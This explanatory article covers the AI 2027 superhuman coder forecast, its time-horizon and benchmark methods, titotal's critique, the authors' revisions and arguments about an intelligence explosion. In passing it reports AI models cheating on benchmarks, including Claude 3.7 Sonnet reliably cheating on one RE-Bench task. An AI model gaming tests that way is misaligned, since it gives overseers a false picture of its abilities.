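# The superhuman coder milestone in AI 2027 and whether automated coding triggers takeoff

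## What a superhuman coder is and how AI 2027 forecast its arrival

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence, on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI, Lifland ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, and Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In March 2027 OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-3, becomes a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming work of AI research as well as the best human engineer, but much faster and with many copies running at once. By December 2027 OpenBrain has an AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

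The story predicts that AI will automate coding at about that date and that automated coding will set off an explosion of further progress. A reader can accept either prediction without the other. *Timelines Forecast*, a companion paper by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), makes the case for the date. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch added their own estimates to the paper.

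### The milestone

On the full definition, a company has a superhuman coder (SC) once it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must finish the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed here means how long a task takes, so an agent that types no faster than a person but needs far fewer attempts could qualify. The agents must also cover every specialism on the staff. AI 2027 expected AI companies to use roughly 5% of their computing power for automated research by then.

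A company with 500 research engineers would gain 15,000 agents, with the combined output of 450,000 copies of its best engineer. Lifland put this more intuitively in episode *50* (2026) of the podcast AXRP, saying the company would not care whether it had the AI or 30 copies of each of its human coders, all sped up 30-fold.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides AI research into implementing experiments (writing, running and monitoring the code) and selecting them (having ideas, deciding which to try and interpreting the results). A superhuman coder only has to match the best humans at implementation. Skill at selection is called research taste, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expected it to come later, because training data for coding is plentiful and a program is easier to grade than a research idea. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain therefore keeps its human engineers after March 2027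 to manage the Agent-3 copies and supply the taste the copies lack. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least as much taste as the median researcher at a leading company, but the definition doesn't require this.

The definition covers only coding, but it is very demanding. An AI could write all of a company's code and still not qualify because it is too slow or too expensive to run in the required numbers. Since December 2025 the authors have mostly forecast a weaker milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), which a company reaches when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

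Beyond the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland set three further milestones, each with a date in the scenario:

- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR), August 2027: does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, taste included, with the same 30-fold speed and numbers.
- Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), November 2027: is about twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one.
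- Artificial superintelligence (ASI), December 2027: has a comparable lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

AI 2027 uses the AI R&D progress multiplier to express how much an AI helps build the next one. The multiplier compares two copies of the same company with the same chips, only one of which may use AI to improve its algorithms. If the company without AI needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5, which is Kokotajlo and Lifland's best guess for a superhuman coder. The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, so progress that comes from buying more chips goes no faster.

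### Extending the time horizon trend

Dating a milestone like this calls for some measured quantity that climbs towards it. Lifland and Jurkovic found one at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Rewriting a tool that simulates financial trades so that it runs 30 times faster takes about eight hours. AI agents then tried the same tasks, and for each agent the researchers fitted a curve relating success to task length:

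p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the agent has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts an 80% chance of success, and it is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

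GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months over those six years, with signs of faster doubling from 2024.

Time horizon extension, the simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods, projects this trend forward until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. They started from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's later figure for the same model as about 20 minutes, a difference equal to less than two months of progress. They used a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. This was a compromise between the seven-month trend since 2019, a 3.5-month trend since 2024 that was based on few data points, and an even faster trend on another coding benchmark.

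Jurkovic and Lifland differed by a factor of 80 in their central estimates of the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's estimate was about 250 working hours, or a month and a half, with a range from 16 to 4,000 hours. He pointed out that METR's human testers, who often failed, would score a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might overtake people at much real coding while its measured horizon was still short. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month projects from real working life could probably automate coding. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people METR timed were new to the code. On a set of METR's own repair jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. To allow for these differences, Lifland raised the requirement, as measured on METR's tasks, to ten working years, with a range from one month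 to 1,200 years.

The shape of the growth was also uncertain. Lifland gave 45% to a constant doubling time, 45% to superexponential growth, where each doubling takes less time than the last, and 10% to a slowdown. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. The argument for superexponential growth is that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Someone who can plan, notice mistakes and recover from them over a month can probably do so over two. In the superexponential case, they assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Lifland told AXRP that this figure had simply seemed roughly reasonable; it wasn't based on a measurement.

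An example shows how much turns on it. Getting from 15 minutes to 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they take 45 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the total is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 29 months.

The table repeats the sum for Lifland's ten working years, at 2,000 hours a year.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
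|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months: late 2028 | 29 months: August 2027 |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland) | about 16 | 73 months: spring 2031 | 37 months: spring 2028 |

The disagreement about the required horizon shifts the forecast by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by about eight months if each doubling is shorter than the last. Even an endless series of these shrinking doublings would take only 45 months. Someone confident that growth is superexponential can therefore forecast an early date without being precise about what a superhuman coder needs.

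A coder that only matches humans on cost and speed is not yet superhuman, so Lifland and Jurkovic added a median of 4 months for the 30-fold improvements. This estimate accounts for AIs already being cheaper and faster than people on METR's tasks. They subtracted 1.2 months because companies have models in-house before releasing them. Together, these adjustments move the forecast from August 2027 to about November. The simulation also let AI speed up AI research along the way, which makes every date earlier.

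The *AI 2027* scenario moves faster than this arithmetic. In March 2027, its AIs complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that would take a skilled human years. Two years of progressively shorter doublings from the central starting values would give a horizon of roughly one working week. Quicker doublings and more help from AI can close that gap, and both are within the forecasters' ranges, but the published scenario is faster than the central case.

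A more basic worry is how well time horizons measure AI ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, confirms that the time a task takes people predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI, but finds a kink in the relationship for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, a range that includes the 15-minute starting point. At the other end, METR has warned since May 2026 that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Jurkovic's requirement is about fifteen times that length and Lifland's more than a thousand times, so both extrapolated to lengths that METR's tests could not check.

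### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland trusted the other method more because it accounts explicitly for the differences between test problems and real work, instead of folding them into a longer required horizon. It starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering problems. People get up to eight hours for each problem, and the problems resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies, such as writing scripts to train models or making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven, dropping one because an AI could do well at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

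The median person scored 0.12 on these problems after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI of early 2025 scored about 0.6, counting the best of several attempts. The forecasters set saturation, when the benchmark has little left to measure, at 1.5, roughly the average score they expected from the best human. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 in 2026. Jurkovic's 80% range for the saturation date ended in November 2026, while Lifland's extended to the start of 2031.

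An AI at that level would still be solving small, self-contained problems with a score available at any moment. Seven gaps separate it from a superhuman coder, and the forecasters estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each would take to cross. Their median estimates were:

| Gap | What the AI must now manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long tasks, with 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
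| Engineering complexity | Files totalling over 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | A vague brief and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times the agents at 30 times the speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
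| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The bottom row is only a guide, because the median of a total is usually somewhat higher than the sum of the medians when the distributions are lopsided. The individual estimates are also extremely uncertain. Lifland's 80% range for the time horizon gap ran from 2 to 144 months.

Most of the difference between Lifland's and FutureSearch's forecasts comes from three rows: complexity, feedback and the unknown remainder. On feedback, FutureSearch's forecasters noted that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times, and that much of the agents' success came from adjusting settings until the score rose. That approach fails when there is no score to check. Lifland answered that any AI able to finish a month-long project would already have learned to work with poor feedback on many parts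 of it. But he conceded that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him without changing real work as much as he would have expected.

To convert these months into dates, the simulation speeds up progress as the gaps close, from slightly above the 2024 pace to the pace a superhuman coder would bring. It also slows the growth of computing power and research staff from about 2028 or 2029, on the assumption that investment cannot keep rising as it has. If an AI saturated RE-Bench at the end of 2026, Lifland's 42.5 months would run to the middle of 2030, but his simulated median was December 2028. Much of the difference comes from the assumed speedup from AI, which was exaggerated by a coding error found later.

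### The dates, and why the story says 2027

These were the medians in April 2025, with 80% ranges in brackets:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no estimate |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

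The bottom row gives each forecaster's median after allowing for factors outside the models, and each is later than the medians from the models. Lifland's median is two to three years later than the output of the simulations he had built. He gave his reasons in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from the AI Futures Project, where he and Kokotajlo work. He wrote that the models might be confused or missing something, and that other ways of thinking about the question mostly pointed to later dates.

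None of the three final medians is 2027. The title reflects the mode, the single most likely year, which can come well before the median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. Suppose the superhuman coder has a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 13% in 2028 and 8% in 2029, with the remaining 51% spread thinly over the decades after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape because the arrival cannot be in the past but may be delayed almost without limit. In Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps simulation, for example, the most likely year was 2027 and the median was the end of 2028.

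The year 2027 was also Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence when the team began writing in early 2024. His median had slipped to 2028 by publication, but the team kept the original timeline, partly because, as Lifland told AXRP, shifting the story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting. Many readers still took the title for a confident prediction, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's opening page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

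## Disputes over the forecast date and how the authors revised it

The most detailed criticism of the forecast came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal and had worked through both the paper and its code. titotal disputed some of the numbers but objected more to the model's structure, and above all to its assumption of superexponential growth, which brings the date forward more than any other assumption.

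### An infinite horizon by December 2028

With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter, even an endless series of doublings takes only 45 months, and titotal drew out the consequences. After n doublings, the time elapsed in months is

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

Solving for n, and doubling the initial 15 minutes that many times, gives the horizon at any date:

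H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

At 45 months the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. Counting from March 2025, that happens in December 2028, regardless of the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

The starting horizon doesn't change the limit either. titotal pointed out that an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would still pass a trillion years on the same schedule. A Reddit user tried something similar on the published simulation, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. The most likely arrival year was still 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many of the simulated futures use a constant doubling time, and 36 extra doublings at 4.5 months each take more than 13 years. In the superexponential futures, where each doubling is faster than the last, the extra doublings take 44 of the 45 months, and all the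 growth from 15 minutes to infinity happens in the last month.

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that the doubling time should depend on how capable the AI is rather than on the calendar date. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be much earlier on the curve, where doublings are slower, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time.

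That answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends on the first doubling time, t₁, and on d, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. The doubling times add up to a limit of t₁/(1 − d). Raising d to 0.92, the median Lifland later adopted, moves the limit from 45 months to 56, and raising it to 0.95 moves it to 90. The April 2025 simulation included no uncertainty in d for the superexponential case.

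### Whether long tasks get easier to extend

titotal found little support for the shape of the curve. A 10% saving per doubling implies that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes only about 60% as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for people and doubted it more for language models, which learn from examples. Tutorials for short jobs are everywhere, and an amateur might get through a week's work by following them, but a year-long project calls for someone with years of experience. The faster growth since 2024 could be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents. A further argument in the paper, that companies now release models sooner after training them, pointed the wrong way: if older models had waited longer for release, true progress had been slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo withdrew that argument.

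They also agreed that their thinking had been underdeveloped, but Lifland decided that his 45% probability for superexponential growth had been too low. His main reason was that an AI that reliably beats people at coding tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon. If such an AI can be built with finite computing power and algorithmic progress, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. He also kept the original argument that skills such as planning carry over from one long task to another.

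These arguments support an upward bend somewhere, but not necessarily one that starts at 15 minutes. Based on his own coding projects, Lifland thinks the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the horizon would not reach one working week until about the end of 2027. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of different doublings without first checking what his answers implied, he got a ratio of about 0.93 between hours and weeks and 0.7 between weeks and years. By his own estimates, the published curve was therefore too steep at the start and too shallow later. He kept its form because he found nothing better that was equally simple.

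### Running the model backwards

titotal also ran the model into the past, where its output can be compared with what happened. The superexponential curve fitted METR's older measurements badly once the simulation included AI's help with research. The model also implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

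A programming error caused much of this. The simulation needed values for the AI R&D progress multiplier between 2025, when Lifland put it at about 1.1, and the arrival of the superhuman coder, when he expected 8.5. He had meant to interpolate the gain over unassisted research, which is the multiplier minus 1. The code interpolated the multiplier itself. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the two methods give

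- as published: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06
- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The published version greatly overestimated how much AI systems short of a superhuman coder would speed up research. When applied to past years, it produced multipliers below 1, which implied that researchers in 2022 would have worked faster without AI. Correcting the error made the median arrival date about nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past well, which the AI Futures Project attributed largely to luck because nobody there had checked the fit before publication.

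Even a good fit to METR's data would have done little to settle the forecast date. titotal drew two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, that were almost indistinguishable over METR's 11 past data points. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then sketched six growth scenarios that someone could defend from the same data. Five put the superhuman coder between mid-2026 and 2035, and in the sixth progress stalls and it never arrives. METR's plain exponential trend gave 2031 for Jurkovic's required horizon and 2035 for Lifland's. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and agreed with it.

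They also conceded some problems with presentation. The simulation used saturation dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment, not the S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. A widely shared graph of the scenario's time horizons did not come from the model, and a separate coding error made its curve rise too fast in 2025.

The project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Lifland's median from the time horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the authors made all the fixes the two had prompted and a few small ones of their own. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

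titotal offered no rival model and advised people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that many decisions depend on a forecast anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on how long legal careers will last, with or without a number attached. Both sides accept that the model cannot pick out a year. They disagree about whether a 30% chance from such a model should move anyone, and the size of the corrections gives titotal the better of that argument as far as the April 2025 figures are concerned. The corrections do not make an early date implausible, however, and titotal's own range of stories includes several.

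### FutureSearch's case for 2033

FutureSearch's forecasters accepted the benchmarks-and-gaps method but still reached a median of 2033. Dan Schwarz, one of the forecasters, explained the difference in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. Their argument does not depend on the shape of the horizon curve, so the dispute with titotal does not affect it.

The largest disagreement was over work with a vague goal and no tests, for which FutureSearch allowed 14 months more than the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates. Today's models learn from human ratings, from models that imitate human raters, or from automatic checks such as software tests. Schwarz argued that if a project takes a person six months, producing examples of it or checking an AI's attempts could take researchers about as long, so building an AI for such projects could hardly take less time. The argument is weaker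 if skills learned on short, checkable tasks transfer to long, vague ones, as Lifland expected.

Large codebases added eight months to the forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic had treated codebase size as another quantity that doubles steadily. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was a different kind of job from a small edit, and that companies might have to create training examples of it. Cost and speed added another seven months, because FutureSearch expected the price of running a model of a given ability to fall about tenfold a year, not fiftyfold.

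The last ten months were for unforeseen difficulties, the most likely being coordination among agents. Even when people have set the goal, such as making one piece of code run faster, a team of agents must choose an approach, divide the work and combine the results. The four differences total 39 months. FutureSearch then added about a year for events outside the model, including government intervention, a war over Taiwan, trouble at a leading company, and the possibility that AI companies would not give superhuman coders full priority.

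### How the model changed in 2025

Lifland began revising the model in May 2025, before titotal's critique appared, on suggestions from Johnson. The biggest change concerned diminishing returns. The first version assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the speed of progress for as long as the speed-up lasted. In the new version, each doubling of cumulative research effort brings the same amount of progress, so a fixed speed-up helps less and less over time. This change alone made the forecast 13 months later under the time horizon method and 8 months later under benchmarks and gaps. Lifland also let superexponential growth begin partway through a simulation, with a probability that rises as horizons lengthen. Lifland and Jurkovic's paper now gives medians of February 2029 and March 2030, 18 and 15 months later than the originals.

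A complete rebuild followed in December, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put the superhuman coder about three to five years later than the time horizon method had. With every parameter at Lifland's median, the old model had given January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth. The new one gave December 2031. The five-year difference from the superexponential case breaks down roughly as follows:

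| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year later |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments counted as an input to progress | 1 year later |

The first row combines diminishing returns with lower multipliers for AI systems that are not yet superhuman coders. The interpolation error accounts for about half of the drop in those multipliers. Only about 0.6 years of the total came from METR's 80% horizons rising more slowly than expected, and the rest came mainly from reconsidering how AI research works. The forecast was never precise to the year, since it moved by years with little new outside evidence.

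Newspapers reported the new model as a delay to a predicted apocalypse. The AI Futures Project objected that the reports compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with a new median, and that some attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. Both forecasters had still substantially pushed back their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

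### From time horizons to coding uplift

From then on the authors mostly forecast the weaker Automated Coder, and their dates began to move earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. METR's revised test suite showed a faster trend, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continued it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

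Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change, based on his judgment of one model, moves the forecast about half a year earlier. Commercial evidence also supported an earlier date. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

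Kokotajlo had never been comfortable relying on time horizons. In December he had written that he would much rather extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers get coding done with AI help, if only someone had the data. By August 2026 he and his colleagues judged that they had enough to try. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assumed that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

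uplift(t) = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t/τ),

where τ is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. From August 2026, that leads to May 2028.

The forecast date depends less on the threshold chosen for an Automated Coder when extrapolating uplift than when extrapolating time horizons. The full model put the coder's uplift at 32 instead of 20, which delays the date by only three and a half months. Forecasters using time horizons had disagreed about the required horizon by a factor of 80. But the uncertainty now lies in the starting level of uplift, which nobody has measured well.

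METR (2026) timed open-source developers working with and without AI tools from late 2025. Those who had taken part in an earlier study finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, which correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals include no speed-up. METR thought the true figures were probably higher, because developers who expected AI to help a lot tended to stay out of the study or withhold the tasks it would help with most. METR also noted that time per task is a poor measure of output now that many developers run several agents at once.

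At the other extreme, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Such surveys are cheap to run, but METR (2026) considers them flawed because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions. Anthropic's engineers may really gain more than open-source volunteers, since they had access to stronger models and the survey came later. Nobody has established how much of the gap between 1.04 and 4 is real.

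The formula shows what that gap does to the date, if each figure in turn is taken as the uplift in August 2026:

| Uplift now | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR, new recruits) | spring 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2 (METR, returning developers) | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff) | September 2027 | May 2027 |

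The doubling time rests on equally thin evidence. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, implying that the gain doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's usual trend. They accepted that staff probably exaggerate their uplift, but argued that this distorts the growth rate only if the exaggeration has been increasing. It could easily have increased at a company whose engineers were growing more enthusiastic about their tools. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

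Another method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. All the methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is modest evidence, since he chose the parameters for each method, and he and his colleagues acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Kokotajlo's final median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would make the dates later.

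| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The return to roughly the original dates is less complete than it looks, because the milestone became easier along the way.

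### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in their scenario. Results varied widely by measure. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the speed of a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the faulty graph.

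The speed-up of AI research was behind schedule, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its level in early 2025. The overall result also depended on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

By August the authors estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise came from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly missed one for SWE-bench. The scenario also had China's government consolidating the country's AI companies by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this, and a measure of speed does not capture that kind of error. They calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

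## The case that automated coding would start an intelligence explosion

The date of automated coding matters so much to Kokotajlo and his colleagues because they expect it to start a feedback loop. AI that speeds up AI research produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. If better algorithms can keep this loop accelerating without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

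### Patel's objections

On the day AI 2027 came out, Dwarkesh Patel raised the main objections with Kokotajlo and Alexander in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. He first asked how soon the field would have reached its 2025 level if superhuman coders had existed in 2017. Kokotajlo replied that researchers would still have had to discover what language models can do, but would have tested their ideas much faster. He guessed that algorithms would have advanced 5 times as fast, but that AI as a whole would have advanced only about 2.5 times as fast, because the supply of chips would have grown at its usual pace. At that rate, eight years of progress would have taken a little over three.

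Patel found that plausible but asked how a fivefold speed-up becomes a thousandfold one within a year. Kokotajlo answered that coding is only the first step. Automated coders still lack research taste, and perhaps organizational skill, but they do the laborious work so quickly that the company overcomes those gaps sooner. The resulting AIs can do the whole job of research, which speeds up progress further. Alexander suggested thinking of the team's timelines as running to 2070 or 2100, with the last 50 to 70 years of progress happening in 2027 and 2028.

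Some people think current AI lacks something essential, such as the human ability to learn from few examples. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects companies to automate AI research first, then use the automated researchers to help make the breakthroughs that such abilities require. On this view, a missing ability would prevent an intelligence explosion only if AI research itself required it.

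Patel found the idea so strange that he thought one might start by giving it a 0.01% chance and demand extremely strong evidence. Alexander denied that "nothing happens" is a neutral starting point. Algorithms already double in efficiency every year or so, and anyone who predicts a halt has to explain it. Some economic models also fit history to a single accelerating curve that flattened around 1960, when population growth slowed, and AIs that do research would remove that limit. These trends are a good reason to reject 0.01%, but they could continue without compressing decades of progress into a year. Kokotajlo agreed that the real dispute was about speed.

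Patel's strongest objection was that AI companies don't seem to be short of researchers. His contacts told him that only 20 to 30 people at a company work on the core team that discovers better ways to train models. If more people would help much, he argued, Google could move its best staff from every department onto the problem and OpenAI could hire every Harvard mathematics PhD, but neither does. Kokotajlo accepted most of this. He listed four inputs to research: the number of researchers, how fast they think, their taste, and the computing power for experiments. AIs would supply so much of the first two that more would hardly help, leaving taste and computing power as the limits. He said his estimates already assumed steeply diminishing returns to adding researchers. But his concession implies that the explosion depends on AIs choosing better experiments, which automated coding alone does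 not provide.

Patel also wondered whether AIs might need data from the outside world to learn as efficiently as people. Kokotajlo replied that for AI research, most of the relevant world is inside the data center, where agents can run experiments and learn from the results. When Patel pointed out that AIs already cheat on benchmarks, Kokotajlo said they could build new ones, but conceded that the process might go wrong.

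Patel, Alexander and Kokotajlo argued longest about whether AIs could organize themselves. Patel doubted that hundreds of thousands of AI copies could learn to work well together within months, because human institutions took thousands of years of trial and error. Alexander compared the copies to ants and bees, which cooperate closely because they share genes, and said companies would train AIs to cooperate. Patel answered that he doubted whether they would know how to cooperate more than whether they would be willing. He guessed that learning this would take five years, while the scenario allowed six to eight months. Kokotajlo replied that at 50 times human speed, five years would give the AIs 250 years of experience. That is a fair point about anything they can learn by thinking and talking, but thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run. Alexander also said that faster research would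 fit decades of cultural evolution into a year, but this assumes the speed-up that Patel was questioning.

Patel has since moved much closer to their view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defends his forecast of superintelligence by 2030.

### How faster coding speeds up research

The figure of 5 comes from the takeoff supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland. They estimate that the coder's 30-fold speed, extra copies and higher average skill together make coding about 100 times as fast. Research speeds up much less because people still have to wait for experiments, discuss results and decide what to try next.

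Saved time alone would give a factor of 5 only if coding took up 80% of the research cycle. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach it another way, by arguing that abundant coding would let a company use its chips better:

| Source of speed-up | What changes | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | The best project can use all the chips at once | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | Extra engineering gets answers from less computing | 1.2 to 2 |
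| Less waste | AIs catch bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments | Each run tests more variables or rules out more confounders | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity | Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest factor depends on how companies divide their chips. Companies now run several projects side by side, because a team with all the chips would leave many idle while it wrote the code for its next experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that raising the best team's share from 20% to 100% would now make it only about 1.5 times as fast. If coding took almost no time, each experiment could start soon after the last one finished, and the same increase might make the team 5 times as fast.

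Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the five ranges gives

2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8.

The 90% range is 3.4 to 10. The product would be 1.9 if every factor were at the bottom of its range and 18 if every factor were at the top. These extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, but the three largest factors are all ways of getting more research out of the same chips, so someone who thinks that is hard would lower all three.

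Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded the resulting speed-up down to 5 and called it a guess. They were cautious partly because the same method gave a speed-up of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, a figure they did not believe. But they also left out any help the coder might give with choosing experiments, which could make the estimate too low.

### From coder to researcher

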